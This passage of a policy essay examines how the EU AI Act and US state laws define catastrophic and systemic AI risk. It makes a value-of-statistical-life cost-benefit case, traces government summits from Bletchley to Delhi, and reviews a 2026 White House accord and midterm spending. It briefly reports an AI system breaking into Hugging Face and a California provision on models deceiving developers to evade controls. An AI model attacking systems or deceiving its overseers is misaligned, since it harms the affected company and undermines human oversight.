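*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, close to the definition that Kaplan and Garrick preferred. Under the Act, a "systemic risk" is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which *AI Act Documents* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built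 on the models. *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)* notes that the Act presumes such a risk once a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Regulators can count operations, unlike deaths, before any harm occurs.

### What a threshold can and can't do

Countable harm works better in a statute than extinction does. A court can establish afterwards whether more than 50 people died, whereas no court would be left to rule on an extinction. Legislators who disagree completely about superintelligence can agree that a chemical attack on a railway station would be a catastrophe. A low threshold also covers larger disasters, including extinction.

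The American definitions quantify severity but not probability. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the developer must decide what that means, perhaps followed later by a judge. Legislators avoided the argument over p(doom) this way, but a company could conclude that an extinction scenario is too speculative to be foreseeable.

Every harm above the threshold falls into the same category. A company preparing for an accident with 60 victims and one preparing for the end of humanity are both managing "catastrophic risk", and a reader of their reports may not notice the difference.

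Some harms fall outside these laws. If an AI contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unconnected incidents, none of the incidents would reach the threshold. A gradual and permanent transfer of power from people to AI systems, which specialists include in existential risk, would not reach it either unless it also killed many people or damaged a lot of property. The laws also exempt lawful military use by the federal government.

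Lawyers could disagree about whether California law required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. The state requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack hurt nobody, but it might still have counted under a provision on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. That provision applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

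These laws mostly require disclosure, a limited response to the concern that superintelligence would kill everyone. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires outside audits. The California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53's approach as "light-touch" and the bill as narrower than its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047.

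### A cost-benefit case for people alive today

Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person. There's no sign that any legislator made this calculation, but government economists routinely make similar comparisons to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that this ordinary method already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters.

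If the trillions of people who might live later count fully, almost any sacrifice by people alive now is worth making to lower the risk of extinction slightly. Voters won't accept that conclusion, and a democratic government can't base its policy on it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids relying on future generations because it counts only what current citizens would pay for their own safety.

Economists call the usual measure the value of a statistical life. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2021, when the country had about 333 million people. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth

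0.001 × 333 million × $11.8 million ≈ $3.9 trillion

to Americans alone. We can also turn the sum around and ask how much a programme would have to achieve. If it cost $400 billion, it would pay for itself by lowering the risk by

$400 billion / (333 million × $11.8 million) ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The calculation ignores the lives of foreigners and of everyone not yet born, and it still supports a very large budget.

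This argument suits officials, who can compare expected deaths across programmes, and it asks nobody to give extra weight to the lost future.

The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the disputed probability. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 10% per decade and Ben puts it at 1%, and both are considering a $400 billion programme that would remove one two-hundredth of the risk. On Anna's estimate, the programme lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points and is worth about $2 trillion. On Ben's, it is worth about $200 billion, half its cost. Anna should therefore vote for the programme and Ben against it, even though they agree about the value of a life, the population and the programme itself. The one two-hundredth is also a guess, with no more data behind it than the 10%.

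Applying the $11.8 million figure to a catastrophe also raises a technical problem, because the figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. Multiplied by the whole US population, it comes to about $3.9 quadrillion, an impossible sum to pay and more than 150 times what the country produced in 2021. The method is reasonable for a risk reduction of one in 10,000 but becomes doubtful as the change in risk grows.

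I wouldn't conclude that the argument fails.

Measures that had the same effect for $10 billion would be worth it on Ben's figure, and even for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. The calculation is most useful for showing that cheap measures are worthwhile, and least useful for judging the expensive ones that people disagree about.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments' interest in catastrophic risk rose quickly in 2023 and then receded. In a speech on 26 October that year, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". As lgonza points out, the declaration did not specifically address extinction.

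Sunak announced the summit about a week after the statement came out, but we can't tell whether he would have done so without it. He had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement. ChatGPT had been out for half a year by then, and Britain wanted to attract the AI industry. The statement gave Sunak a sentence to quote and perhaps some political cover.

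The next big summits, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, had other priorities, as their names suggest. In Paris, JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's closing statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month as the Paris summit.

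By the time of the Paris summit, Britain and the United States had new governments, and companies were promising to invest enormous sums in AI. Those changes would probably have moved the agenda towards growth whatever words campaigners had chosen. The shift is therefore weak evidence for critics who might say that governments had grown tired of extinction warnings.

### Washington after the September warnings

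Official attention returned in September 2026, after the break-in, the resignation at Anthropic and the executives' calls to slow down. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

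Trump gave the subject a ceremony at the White House but rejected the slowdown that several of the executives had just asked for. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Kingdon's account fits the accord quite well. The state laws already covered outside evaluation and internal controls, so the companies could agree to things that some of them had to do anyway. The accord had too many possible causes to show what any message achieved. An AI had attacked a company, executives were asking for coordination, and an election was five weeks away.

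Congress had several proposals before it, including the AI Kill Switch Act and a bill by Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in late October, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if their share prices collapse. That resolution addresses a financial disaster rather than loss of life.

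### AI in the November midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 2026). Public First, which Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped fund, backed candidates who wanted stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules instead of state laws.

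| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress elected |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest contest with Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. Both laws address catastrophic risk, but the two results provide little evidence of what voters think about it.

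The advertisements are a further reason for doubt. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first ads praised a Texas Republican as a Trump conservative and did not mention AI directly. Leading the Future existed only to influence AI policy, but it evidently thought voters would rather hear about something else.

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats another exit poll result, that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This does not prove that AI was highly salient, because people can call any number of issues a major factor, and the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

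Data centres seem to have mattered in the midterm elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on the issue and beat Republican incumbents. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Democrats also did well where data centres were not an issue, so an unpopular president may explain more of their victories than AI does.

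Extinction came up occasionally in the midterms. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology executives "build bunkers" while warning of human extinction. He was criticizing the executives more than warning voters about AI. No published result separates voters who feared a catastrophe from voters who disliked billionaires or power lines, so there is no good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk swung the midterms.

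Politicians may act on the election result whatever caused it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Some Democrats in the new House majority are promising to investigate technology companies, which they can do without a new law. Passing a law is much harder. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it. Campaigners will therefore need the support of some Republican senators.
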